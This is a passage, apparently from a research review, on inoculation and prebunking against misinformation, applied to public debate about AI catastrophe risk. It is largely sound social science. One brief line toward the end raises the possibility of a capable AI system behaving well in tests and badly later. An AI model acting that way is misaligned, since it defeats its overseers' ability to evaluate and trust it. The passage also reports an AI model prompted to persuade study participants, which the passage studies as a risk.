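In the text experiment, some participants read the same message again after about eight days. Three weeks later, they remembered much more of it than people who had read it once, and the effect on resistance was 0.48, compared with 0.28. The difference in effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), so rereading probably strengthens resistance, but this is not established. A five-minute version of the game also improved memory, but it did not clearly improve people's ratings of misleading posts.

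The last video experiment compared three boosters, each shown about nine days after the original video:

- a repeat of the original, with both its warning and its explanation
- a threat video, which used emotional music and a warning but explained nothing
- a memory video, which explained the technique again without the warning

After 29 days, the effect was 0.23 for people who got no booster, 0.26 for those who saw the threat video, 0.25 for those who saw the original video again and 0.44 for those who saw the memory video. The memory video group performed better than people had immediately after the original video. None of the boosters significantly increased motivation.

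The poor result for the threat video fits the view that warnings alone do little. The result for the repeat is harder to explain, because it improved memory scores by 0.66 questions, slightly more than the memory video (0.54), yet barely improved people's ability to spot manipulation. Remembering a video's content may not be enough to apply its lesson, or one of the two results may be partly due to chance. Someone planning a campaign could reasonably choose a short reminder that explains the point again, but only one experiment supports choosing that over a simple repeat.

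Taking a test may also have acted as a booster, since everyone in this experiment practiced by rating posts immediately after the first video. In the earlier video studies, where the researchers tested separate groups at each point, the effect was no longer significant within two weeks. So 0.23 is a generous estimate for someone who watches a clip online and never thinks about it again.

### Why inoculation is not a primacy effect

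Inoculation depends on a warning and a refutation, while a primacy effect depends on an argument's position. The two are easy to confuse because inoculation usually comes before the argument it is meant to counter. Researchers can separate them by removing the refutation from the first message or by moving it to the end.

In Fransen and colleagues' replication, a supportive message, which makes the favourable case first without refuting opposing arguments, gave almost no protection against the later attack. The students gave their final ratings days after the defence and immediately after the attack, when Miller and Campbell would expect the more recent message to have more influence. This timing probably put both defences at a disadvantage, but the refutational one still helped.

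McGuire's follow-up experiment moved the defence. Half of the defended beliefs received the defence before the attack, and the other half received it afterwards.

| Defence and type of attack | Defence first | Attack first |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only, new objections | 10.54 | 10.42 |
| Refutational only, same objections | 12.16 | 12.31 |
| Refutational only, new objections | 9.96 | 9.62 |
| Both defences, same objections | 11.51 | 12.19 |
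| Both defences, new objections | 11.25 | 11.66 |

The defence worked about equally well before and after the attack. The two defences together did slightly better after it, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). The content of the defence mattered much more than its timing.

McGuire warned that the order of messages may matter less when people read everything in one session. A longer gap between messages would be more realistic, but it would also favour whichever message came last, so a researcher would need extra control groups to measure that advantage. Maertens and colleagues note that inoculation can also help people who have already encountered the misleading claim. Researchers call this therapeutic inoculation.

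A group that reaches the public first with a one-sided case about AI risk does not inoculate its audience, who may be confident for a while but change their minds when they hear a good objection. A group that arrives later can still answer the arguments people have already heard.

### When the audience already holds a view

McGuire did not expect all of these findings to apply to controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them don't need a refutation to learn that their belief is vulnerable. They may therefore pay more attention to supportive arguments and avoid refutations because these remind them of strong objections. If McGuire was right, the gap between the two defences should be smaller for controversial beliefs.

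The evidence on this is old and mixed. Szybillo and Heslin (1973), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, tested a controversial issue in marketing and found refutational defences still worked better than supportive ones. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, also found results favouring inoculation when people had to defend a disputed belief in a group. But Isaacs and Atkins (1972), in *Effect of Using Truisms of Different Involvement Levels*, found McGuire's predictions held for a truism people cared little about and failed for one they cared about more.

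Truisms are also harder to find than they used to be. When Fransen and colleagues asked 56 students how strongly they believed the original truisms, average belief ranged from 6.25 to 11.73, and none reached the required 13 points. Even with the two truisms they chose, they excluded 188 people whose belief in at least one was below 10. Their main result therefore comes from people who already strongly agreed with the truisms.

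Few opinions about AI catastrophe have that kind of support. The closest may be the widely shared view that the government should keep AI under human control, which many people could hold without ever having heard a serious argument against it. But people disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so there is no shared belief for a single message to protect.

The effect of a refutation depends on what its audience already believes. If people agree with the communicator, it may protect their view. If they have no opinion, it may create one, which is ordinary persuasion. If they disagree, they don't hold the belief it is meant to protect, and they will probably treat it as another argument from the other side. These differences don't settle whether anyone should try to inoculate people against claims that experts still dispute.

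If an experiment measures belief only at the end, persuasion can look like protection. In the climate experiment, inoculated people finished with a higher estimate than they started with, so the message had changed their view as well as protected it. Fransen and colleagues recommend measuring belief before the inoculation message, after it, and again after the opposing argument. Any change between the first two measurements is persuasion, and a smaller loss between the last two than among people who weren't inoculated is resistance.

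## Whether prebunking improves judgment or only adds distrust

An experiment that counts only the misleading items people reject would give a perfect score to someone who doubts everything. Many researchers have scored inoculation in roughly this way. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants and reports that inoculation made misleading content seem less credible (d = 0.35). That figure can't show whether people became better at telling misleading content from sound content, which researchers call discernment, or just trusted everything less. The latter would be a response bias, a general tendency to call claims misleading or to call them sound.

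### How to separate judgment from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators in the Second World War, measures discernment and response bias separately. An operator who called every blip a plane would never miss a plane but would often raise the alarm over static.

To apply the theory to news, researchers need two numbers. H is the share of misleading items that a person flags as misleading, and F is the share of sound items that the person wrongly flags. Discernment is written d′ ("d prime") and response bias is written c:

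d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1. Someone who is guessing has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means better discernment. A negative c means the person leans toward flagging things, and a positive c means they lean toward accepting them.

Suppose a reader flags 70% of misleading articles about AI and 30% of sound ones, then takes a short course on spotting misinformation. The table shows two possible results.

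| Reader | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 |
| After, with better discernment | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| After, with more suspicion | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.04 | −0.32 |

H rises to 0.80 in both cases, so an experiment that used only misleading articles would show the same success. But the reader in the last row is no better at telling the two kinds of article apart.

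More suspicion can do a lot of harm when most news is sound. If 50 out of 1,000 articles are misleading, the more suspicious reader catches 5 more of them than before but rejects 114 more sound ones. The reader with better discernment also catches 5 more, but rejects 95 fewer sound ones.

Subtracting F from H is a common shortcut, but the difference can change when readers become more suspicious without becoming more discerning. A very trusting reader with H = 0.28 and F = 0.05 has a d′ of about 1.06, almost the same as the reader in the first row, but the difference is 0.23 for the trusting reader and 0.40 for the other. Added suspicion alone could therefore raise the trusting reader's score by 0.17, which would look like progress. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the plan for a new meta-analysis, gives this bias as one reason for using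 d′ and c instead.

When people rate items on a scale, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen sound item as more reliable than a randomly chosen misleading one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who always rates the sound item higher. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the d′ values of 1.05 and 1.68 in the table correspond to AUCs of about 0.77 and 0.88.

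### The case that games mainly add suspicion

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) re-analysed five published papers about *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. Some of the original researchers had collected ratings of true items but left them out of their main analysis or their paper.

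In seven of the eight sets of results for the games, players became significantly more suspicious of news in general. Their discernment hardly changed. In one experiment, the AUC of 96 *Bad News* players went from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily have been chance. On a bias scale from −1 (accepts everything) to +1 (rejects everything), the same players moved from 0.07 to 0.24.

The largest dataset, from 13,564 online players, did show better discernment, with AUC rising from 0.88 to 0.91. But players rated only two true items and three false ones. The researchers had invented the false items. The true ones had been in the news around the world, and players already rated them near the top of the scale.

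Four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada then ran their own experiments with 353 participants, using eight true posts where the study they were repeating had used three (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*). Playing *Bad News* lowered belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.51. The game had no detectable effect on AUC, a measure of how well people tell true posts from false ones. A Bayesian test favoured no effect by about 8 to 1.

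One study of 1,002 people in India seemed to be an exception, because discernment improved clearly after the game (d = 0.45). However, everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham recruited 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discernment did not improve, even among those who saw the headlines in the original order, so easier headlines probably don't explain the earlier result, which remains unexplained. The new sample was too small to rule out a modest gain.

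Other ways of fighting misinformation can make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts, then rated three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

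In the United States, a fact-check that named the politician behind a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and raised scepticism of true ones by 0.11. Only fact-checks improved Americans' ability to tell true statements from false ones. In Poland, no intervention improved this ability, and news stories about misinformation reduced it when they didn't mention that misinformation is rare. None of the effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the added scepticism had disappeared.

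### Large analyses that disagree

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reports almost the opposite. This method can compare several interventions even if no single experiment tested them all against each other. Inoculation and media literacy training did not improve discernment, but they made people more likely to call information false. Paying people for correct answers improved discernment without this side effect. So some mistakes probably come from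 lack of effort, which a lesson in manipulation techniques may not fix.

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation (d = −0.36) and raised that of real information (d = 0.20).

| Analysis | What it covered | Discernment | General suspicion |
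|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Two games | Little or no gain | Increased |
| Meta-analysis of 42 studies | Inoculation in several formats | Improved | Not measured separately, but real information gained credibility |
| Simchon and colleagues | Inoculation games and videos | Improved | No increase |
| Network meta-analysis | Inoculation and other interventions | No gain from inoculation | Increased |

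### Why similar data give different answers

Some of the disagreement comes from which experiments each team included. Two games may not represent every form of inoculation. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that for the experiments included in both the 2023 meta-analysis and the re-analysis of the games, the meta-analysis also shows mostly lower credibility for real news.

A single small experiment can also miss a real but modest improvement. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's results, AUC rose in seven of the eight sets for players and fell in none. A simple average of the published figures gives a gain of about 0.02 for players and almost none for the comparison groups. The players' gain is roughly equivalent to the reader in the earlier example flagging 72% of misleading articles instead of 70%, and 28% of sound ones instead of 30%. A large pooled analysis could detect such a change,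 although few people would notice it in daily life.

Suspicion rose clearly in most of the games data, so low statistical power doesn't explain the disagreement about it. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford cautions that all 33 experiments behind the favourable result came from the same extended research group, so they may share a flaw that a larger sample cannot correct. For example, if the false items contained unusually obvious tricks, training people to spot those tricks would raise scores without helping much with real news. Stafford still became more favourable to inoculation after reading the analysis. Stafford also cites Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence against inoculation, but they did not test inoculation, so the Canadian replications are a better example.

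Statistical choices can change the answer even within one dataset. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, showed 1,583 people in Britain one of three 90-second inoculation videos or an unrelated video about freezer burn. Participants then rated 12 social media posts for how manipulative they were. The researchers had paired each manipulative post with one on the same subject that left out the manipulation. The table shows each video's effect on posts about its own subject, compared with the unrelated video.

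| Subject of the video | Manipulative posts seemed more manipulative | Discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Polarising content | d = 0.41 | d = 0.20 |
| Conspiracy theories | d = 0.30 | d = 0.17, not significant |
| Fake experts | d = 0.21 | d = 0.02, not significant |

All three videos made people more critical of manipulative posts, but only the one about polarising content clearly improved discernment. In a follow-up exploratory analysis that used every individual rating and allowed for differences between posts, all three videos improved discernment, though two of the effects were barely significant (p = 0.045 and p = 0.049). Both analyses rely on differences in average ratings, which don't always separate discernment from bias.

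People who had watched the video about fake experts also rated the non-manipulative posts in the other two categories as more manipulative (d = 0.28 and 0.22). A second experiment, with 1,603 people, tested three videos about logical fallacies. Again, only one video improved discernment. It covered the straw man fallacy, in which someone refutes an exaggerated version of an opponent's argument. A video about moving the goalposts, or changing what would count as proof after a challenge, seemed to increase distrust of both fallacious and sound posts.

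Some inoculation messages probably improve discernment a little, while *Bad News* on its own probably increases suspicion more than it improves judgment. The evidence that inoculation can improve discernment is stronger than the evidence that it does so without side effects. The average effect across all formats is also a poor guide to the effect of any particular message, since two videos of the same length by the same researchers can have quite different effects.

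### Inoculation on YouTube

People in an experiment usually watch the whole video and answer questions straight afterwards. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested two of their inoculation videos in a more ordinary setting by running them as advertisements on YouTube. One video was about emotionally manipulative language and the other about false dichotomies, which present two options as if no others existed. Within a day, the researchers showed some viewers a headline that used one of these techniques and asked them to identify it. They asked similar people who had not seen the video the same question. About 22,000 people answered, and those who had seen a video were about 5% better on average at recognizing the technique.

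This is good evidence that a short advert can teach something to people who hadn't volunteered to be taught. The question asked which technique the headline used, so viewers couldn't answer correctly just by calling it manipulative. But the test included no sound headlines, so the researchers could not tell whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation in honest reporting. Their earlier laboratory tests of the videos did include neutral posts.

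Recognising manipulation may not change what people share. The 2023 meta-analysis found no significant effect of inoculation on intention to share misinformation (p = 0.12), while *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* reports a modest reduction (d = 0.23). Both figures are based on what people said they would share, which may differ from what they do when scrolling through posts from friends.

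### Teaching people to recognise sound claims

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why *Bad News* might fail to improve discernment. The game teaches a lot about spotting false news and little about recognising true news. Some of the warning signs it teaches also appear in good journalism, since reputable newspapers can cover a subject in a polarised way. An emotional article about AI could be manipulative or an accurate report of something alarming. The game also teaches explicit rules, although people often judge headlines fairly well by intuition.

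Practice with feedback may help with the first problem. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding exercises to the game. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of one experiment with 2,558 people, discernment improved with the exercises but not with the game alone. The gain was tiny (d = 0.06).

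Another approach is to tell people that a persuasive claim can still be true. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught participants about 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear or authority, and gave them three practice claims with feedback. The full version included a reminder that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. The 749 participants, all US adults, each rated 7 true and 13 false claims on a seven-point scale. An AI model wrote all the false claims.

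Across all claims, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points larger with the full briefing than with none, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The gap was 0.42 points larger for claims on unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and 0.04 points larger for claims on familiar ones. The briefing did not make people cynical, since average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group.

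It is not clear that the reminder caused that, because people who learned the strategies without it believed true claims just as much. The reminder made a much clearer difference when Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to AI models and asked them to rate claims. Without the reminder, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowered its ratings of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and became worse at telling true claims from false ones. With the reminder, it became better at telling them apart than it had been with no briefing.

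The result for unfamiliar claims is encouraging for a subject like AI risk, which many people know little about. But the lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero, and participants rated the claims soon after the briefing.

### Before, during or after the claim

The alternative to prebunking is debunking, or correcting a misleading claim after people have encountered it. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested when a short fact-check works best. In two experiments, 2,683 people read 18 true and 18 false headlines and judged how accurate they were. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside the headline, and some saw it just after giving their rating. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

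| When the tag appeared | Misclassified headlines after one week, compared with no tags |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in the first experiment, 5.7% fewer in the second |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |

Brashier and colleagues think tags after the headline worked best because they acted as feedback. People had already judged the headline, and learning whether they were right made the answer easier to remember. Those who saw the tag first may have paid little attention to the headline and so failed to link it with the word "false". If the main problem were that people refuse to give up beliefs they have already formed, the early tags should have worked best.

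The experiment is weak evidence against inoculation, because a tag gives no reasons and no practice in answering an argument. It also tested people on the same headlines they had seen tagged, so they could do well just by remembering the tags. McGuire's refutations, which did give reasons, worked about equally well before and after an attack.

Later comparisons also disagree on whether prebunking or debunking works better. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady and colleagues (2021) showed people a strongly worded warning before a false political headline and followed them for two weeks. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite the study as evidence that prebunking can work better than debunking, but the benefit was brief and partisan bias returned.

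In 2024, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues published a larger test of fuller messages, with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Participants read misinformation about climate change or COVID-19. Some first read a prebunk about common misleading strategies, and others read a debunk afterwards. Both helped on nearly every measure. The debunks worked slightly better, but they had the advantage of answering a claim people had already read.

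A correction can be specific, but in practice someone has to notice the claim, check it and reach the people who saw it. Brashier and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers flag only a small fraction of false content. Tagging some stories as false may also lead readers to assume that untagged ones are accurate. A lesson about a technique can cover claims that nobody has checked, but readers still have to decide for themselves whether a particular claim is misleading.

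## Prebunking when the question itself is disputed

Researchers can score a prebunking experiment only if they know which items are misleading. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) describes a typical design. Before that year's US general election, participants read either an AI-written article refuting an election myth or an unrelated one about return-to-office policies. The researchers then measured belief in the myths and confidence in facts about elections. Public records can be used to tell the myths from the facts.

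Researchers can't check estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe against any record. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament mostly gave answers between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, so a researcher who marks "30%" as misinformation is judging that answer by their own opinion.

The result of a discernment test can reverse depending on which articles the researcher counts as misleading. Suppose a test contains ten articles arguing that the risk is high and ten arguing that it is low, and a reader flags seven of the first ten and three of the others as misleading. A researcher who thinks the risk is low would give this reader a discernment score (d′) of 1.05. One who thinks the risk is high would score the same answers at −1.05, which is worse than guessing. The two researchers would also disagree about whether a message that made people reject every high estimate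 had helped or harmed them.

### What communicators can fairly prebunk

Prebunking is easier to justify when people who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree that a claim is wrong. The table gives examples from both sides.

| Claim | How to check it | Fair to prebunk? |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known researcher "admitted" that extinction is certain, in a quotation nobody can trace | Look for the original interview or paper | Yes, as a misquotation |
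| AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 10% | Read the survey question, which also covered a permanent loss of power | Yes, as a factual error |
| Programmers write every rule an AI system follows, so it cannot surprise them | Look at how developers train these systems | Yes, as a factual error |
| Killer robots come from films, so the danger is imaginary | Examine the logic | Yes, as a fallacy |
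| Nobody has proved AI safe, so it will probably kill everyone | Examine the logic | Yes, as a fallacy |
| The chance of catastrophe this century is 30%, or 0.1% | No agreed method | No |
| Faults in today's systems will give developers enough warning about stronger ones | Experts dispute it | No |

Refuting a fallacy removes one bad reason for a conclusion but doesn't show whether the conclusion is true. For example, someone who learns that films are a poor reason to dismiss AI risk has not learned that the risk is high.

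A communicator can also point out that two estimates conflict without saying which is wrong. The AI researchers' median estimate was 5% for a catastrophe by any route but 10% for one caused by loss of control. These conflict because the first includes the second, but either could be the better guess.

Accurate refutations can still mislead through the choice of which errors to refute. If a campaign refuted ten real errors made by people who fear AI and none made by people who don't, readers might conclude that the whole case for concern consists of such errors.

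The same difficulty affects proposals to fight misinformation about AI risk in general. In 2018 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) published a paper on misinformation about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. In *October Newsletter*, Baum explains that the paper emphasises stopping such misinformation from spreading, because psychologists have found it hard to correct afterwards. Later comparisons of prebunking and debunking don't consistently support this preference for prevention. A prebunking campaign would also need a definition of misinformation that people on both sides could accept, or it would be advocacy.

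### Nanotubes and fracking

The closest experimental analogue is *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Toby Bolsen and James Druckman, 2015), which tested warnings about two disputed technologies. The paper defines politicisation as stressing the ordinary uncertainty of science to cast doubt on a scientific consensus.

The researchers surveyed 2,484 Americans about either carbon nanotubes or hydraulic fracturing (fracking), which extracts oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock. They randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. One group received no information, one read scientific information about the technology, and one read a politicised version. The other three read the politicised version with a warning before it, a correction after it, or a correction plus encouragement to form an accurate opinion. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen, 2018), a set of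 slides on this research, gives average support for each technology on a 7-point scale.

| Condition | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Scientific information | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| Politicised information | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| Warning, then politicised information | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| Politicised information, then correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| Politicised information, then correction, with encouragement to be accurate | 4.71 | 4.60 |

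Politicising the information lowered support by almost 4 points. The warning prevented 91% of that loss for fracking and 82% for nanotubes. The correction recovered about 44% in each case, rising to 69% for fracking and 60% for nanotubes when people were encouraged to be accurate. Anxiety followed the same pattern. For fracking, it averaged 4.04 on a 5-point scale among people who read the politicised information alone, 2.06 among those who read the warning first and 3.31 among those who read the correction afterwards.

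The correction was the last thing people read, so a recency effect should have favoured it. A warning may work better because people read the politicised claim sceptically from the start and don't have to revise an opinion they have just formed. But McGuire found no such advantage for defences that came first, and Brashier and colleagues found that tags worked best after a headline.

The effects are also so large that they are unlikely to carry over to other topics at full strength. People who saw the warning scored about 3.9 standard deviations higher on fracking than those who saw only the politicised information, and about 2.6 higher on nanotubes. These effects are six to nine times the average for inoculation in Banas and Rains's meta-analysis, which was 0.43.

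The protection found in the fracking experiment did not appear for climate change. In July 2014, Bolsen and Druckman gave 924 Democrats and Republicans a statement of the scientific consensus that humans are causing climate change. Among people who knew relatively little about politics and energy, the statement raised belief in human causes by about half a point in both parties. A politicising claim beforehand eliminated the gain, and neither a warning nor a correction restored it. Knowledgeable Democrats accepted the statement despite the politicising claim, while knowledgeable Republicans were unmoved by the statement even without that claim. With only a few dozen people per condition, these comparisons could have missed a modest benefit from the warning or correction, but they would probably have detected protection as strong as in the fracking experiment.

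AI is much more familiar than carbon nanotubes were, and it divides the parties less than climate change does. A warning about AI arguments might therefore work better than the one about climate change and worse than the one about nanotubes.

The bigger obstacle is that these warnings defended a scientific consensus. Where experts agree, it can be accurate to warn people that someone will exaggerate the uncertainty. But expert estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude, so the same warning would misrepresent the evidence, whether it came from people confident of disaster or people confident of safety.

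The experiment also measured support for a technology rather than accuracy, and its results give no reason to think that a warning protects only true messages. If an AI company told customers that its product was safe and that critics would politicise the science, the warning might protect the safety claim even if that claim was false.

### When a weak argument comes first

Many people who write about AI risk worry about the opposite problem, that their own side's bad arguments will make the public reject the good ones. Rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and AI, call this "idea inoculation". The idea goes back at least to Alexander's blog post *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), named after the mild virus that protects people from smallpox. Alexander says inoculation happens when someone hears several weak arguments against a position and becomes immune to stronger ones.

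The post cites no experiment, but gives the example of a Christian who hears that Jesus was copied from the god Mithras. The believer opens a history book, finds that the claim is false, and takes the next argument for atheism less seriously. Alexander was mainly worried that people who spend their time debunking homeopathy and moon-landing hoaxes will come to think all false beliefs are obvious and stop doubting their own.

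McGuire's procedure also refuted the weak argument, and later researchers kept that step. Compton, who studies inoculation, uses the term "refutational preemption" for raising a challenge to a belief and answering it.

In Alexander's example, the believer refutes the weak argument by looking up Mithras. If the believer hadn't done so, the argument might have been mildly persuasive. McGuire's experiments therefore support idea inoculation only for people who notice what is wrong with the weak argument or hear someone else explain it.

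Someone who watches *The Terminator* (1984), for example, sees a machine intelligence start a nuclear war and send a robot to kill people. The film doesn't refute this story, and it may make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine. A columnist may later refute it by writing that some people fear an uprising of hateful robots and explaining why that is absurd. The column contains all three parts of McGuire's recipe: notice of an attack, a weak version of it, and a reply.

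It is unclear whether that reply protects readers against the serious case, because that case concerns capable systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, which requires neither hatred nor robot bodies. Papageorgis and McGuire found in 1961 that refuting some objections to a belief also protected it against new ones. Banas and Rains's meta-analysis supports this, although McGuire found no such protection in a single-session follow-up. Protection seems more likely if readers don't notice that the argument is new. A reader who hears "AI could escape human control" and thinks of the film may reuse the columnist's reply without checking whether it applies.

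Careless arguments for doom can also do damage by making listeners doubt that a stronger case exists. Suppose a campaigner says that AI will kill everyone because clever species always wipe out less clever ones. A listener can think of counterexamples at once, and may also reason that a campaigner with a better argument would have used it. If campaigners would say something this weak 20% of the time when a strong case exists and 60% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1/3. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that a strong case exists should then lower that to 3.6%.

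*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* reports an experiment on this kind of inference. A contestant with a stake in the answer showed participants one stick from a set, and participants then judged whether the sticks in the set were long or short on average. Slightly favourable evidence backfired mainly among people who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. The experiment explains how a weak argument can lower belief in its own conclusion, but it did not test whether people then resist a stronger argument.

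In principle, the poor quality of the first argument shouldn't matter once the listener hears a strong case, because they then know that one exists. Their estimate of the risk stays lower if they fail to revise their earlier inference or if they stop listening. At 3.6%, the listener would already be below the 5% threshold at which the reader in the earlier example stopped reading about AI risk.

Some sceptics do seem to have stopped thinking about the subject early. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* is based on interviews with 22 sceptics in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It also reports that, in earlier casual conversations, some sceptics reasoned well, while others relied on convincingly refuted arguments without having come across the refutations, and had stopped thinking about the subject. This is consistent with idea inoculation,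 but people can stop thinking about a subject for many reasons, and nobody recorded which argument these sceptics had heard first.

Outreach can also produce careless arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* points out that many people who recruit others into AI safety are not experts in it. Because they want newcomers to start contributing, they have an incentive not to worry much about whether their arguments are solid.

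A direct test of idea inoculation would need three groups. The first would read a weak argument for AI catastrophe, the second would read the same argument with a refutation, and the third would read something unrelated. All three would then read the strongest case for concern. If weak arguments are enough to inoculate people, the first group should end up less concerned than the third. If only the second group ends up less concerned than the third, the refutation is responsible, and campaigners should worry more about critics who refute their weakest arguments than about the arguments themselves.

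### Warnings about motives

Public figures on both sides also prepare audiences to distrust the other side's motives. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Dario Amodei's November proposals for AI legislation "regulatory capture". The phrase means that an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. Someone who hears this before reading the proposals may see mandatory testing as a way to keep out competitors.

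Critics who call extinction talk a distraction are sometimes objecting to its consequences and sometimes to the motives behind it. In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. A person can agree with that headline and still think that everyone who warns of doomsday is sincere. Critics are questioning motives when they add that companies talk about extinction to avoid questions about harms they are causing now.

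People worried about AI risk have issued their own warnings about industry. In October 2018, GCRI's *October Newsletter* compared the debate about AI with the one about global warming, because highly profitable industries largely drive the risks in both. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) examined how doubts about superintelligence could be used for political ends. Readers who first encounter the comparison with fossil fuel companies may mistake a sincere sceptic for a lobbyist.

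Experiments suggest such warnings are powerful. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018), 439 students and 199 other adults read scientific claims, each paired with an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist appeared to do as much damage as attacks on the evidence, and allegations of a conflict of interest as much as allegations of fraud. Ralph Barnes told PsyPost (2018) that people should wait for a replication before relying on the result.

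If this finding holds up, accurately pointing out a speaker's conflict of interest could reduce support for a sound argument as much as proving that its evidence was bad. Nearly every prominent speaker on AI risk would be vulnerable to this, since company heads have shares, safety researchers have grants, and critics have books and reputations.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political issues with an AI model instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that AI models can have motives other than accuracy, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side.

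The warning reduced attitude change by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the model would argue had no detectable additional effect. The warning's absolute effect was small, about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations had not moved people very far. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

This warning worked even though it refuted no argument, whereas the threat video that Maertens and colleagues used as a booster did not work. Timing could explain the difference. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before they met the persuader it described, and they gave their opinions right after. The threat video came nine days after a lesson and almost three weeks before the final test.

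It is less clear how the warning affected people's responses to good arguments. Orchinik and Rand chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so the warning may have prevented some worthwhile persuasion. In the housing experiment, they told the model to use either facts or emotional appeals, and the warning's effect did not vary significantly across their topics and studies. They did not test whether people resisted misleading arguments more than sound ones, and they recommend that future researchers test this.

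A warning that weakens all arguments by the same proportion would do the most harm to the best ones. Suppose a sound argument would move a reader 20 points and a poor one 4. A warning that halves both effects takes 10 points from the sound argument and 2 from the poor one. If each side persuades the public to discount the other's arguments, people will stay close to their initial beliefs, even when the evidence strongly favours one side.

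Some discounting is reasonable, because a listener who cannot check a claim has to rely on the speaker, and a speaker with a stake in the claim is less reliable. In the earlier example, a researcher's figure of 10% had a likelihood ratio of 2 and raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 2% to about 3.9%. If the researcher's employer benefits from alarm, the researcher might have a 0.8 probability of quoting that figure if the danger is real and 0.7 if it is not, and the listener's estimate should rise only to 2.3%.

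A speaker's motives matter much less when listeners can check the argument for themselves. A proof that two estimates contradict each other is equally good whoever presents it. An interested speaker may leave out contrary evidence, but the remedy is to look for what is missing. The possibility that Amodei's company might profit from a set of rules is a reason to read them carefully and ask competitors about them, but it has little bearing on whether a capable system could behave well in tests and badly later.

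### Experiments on AI risk itself

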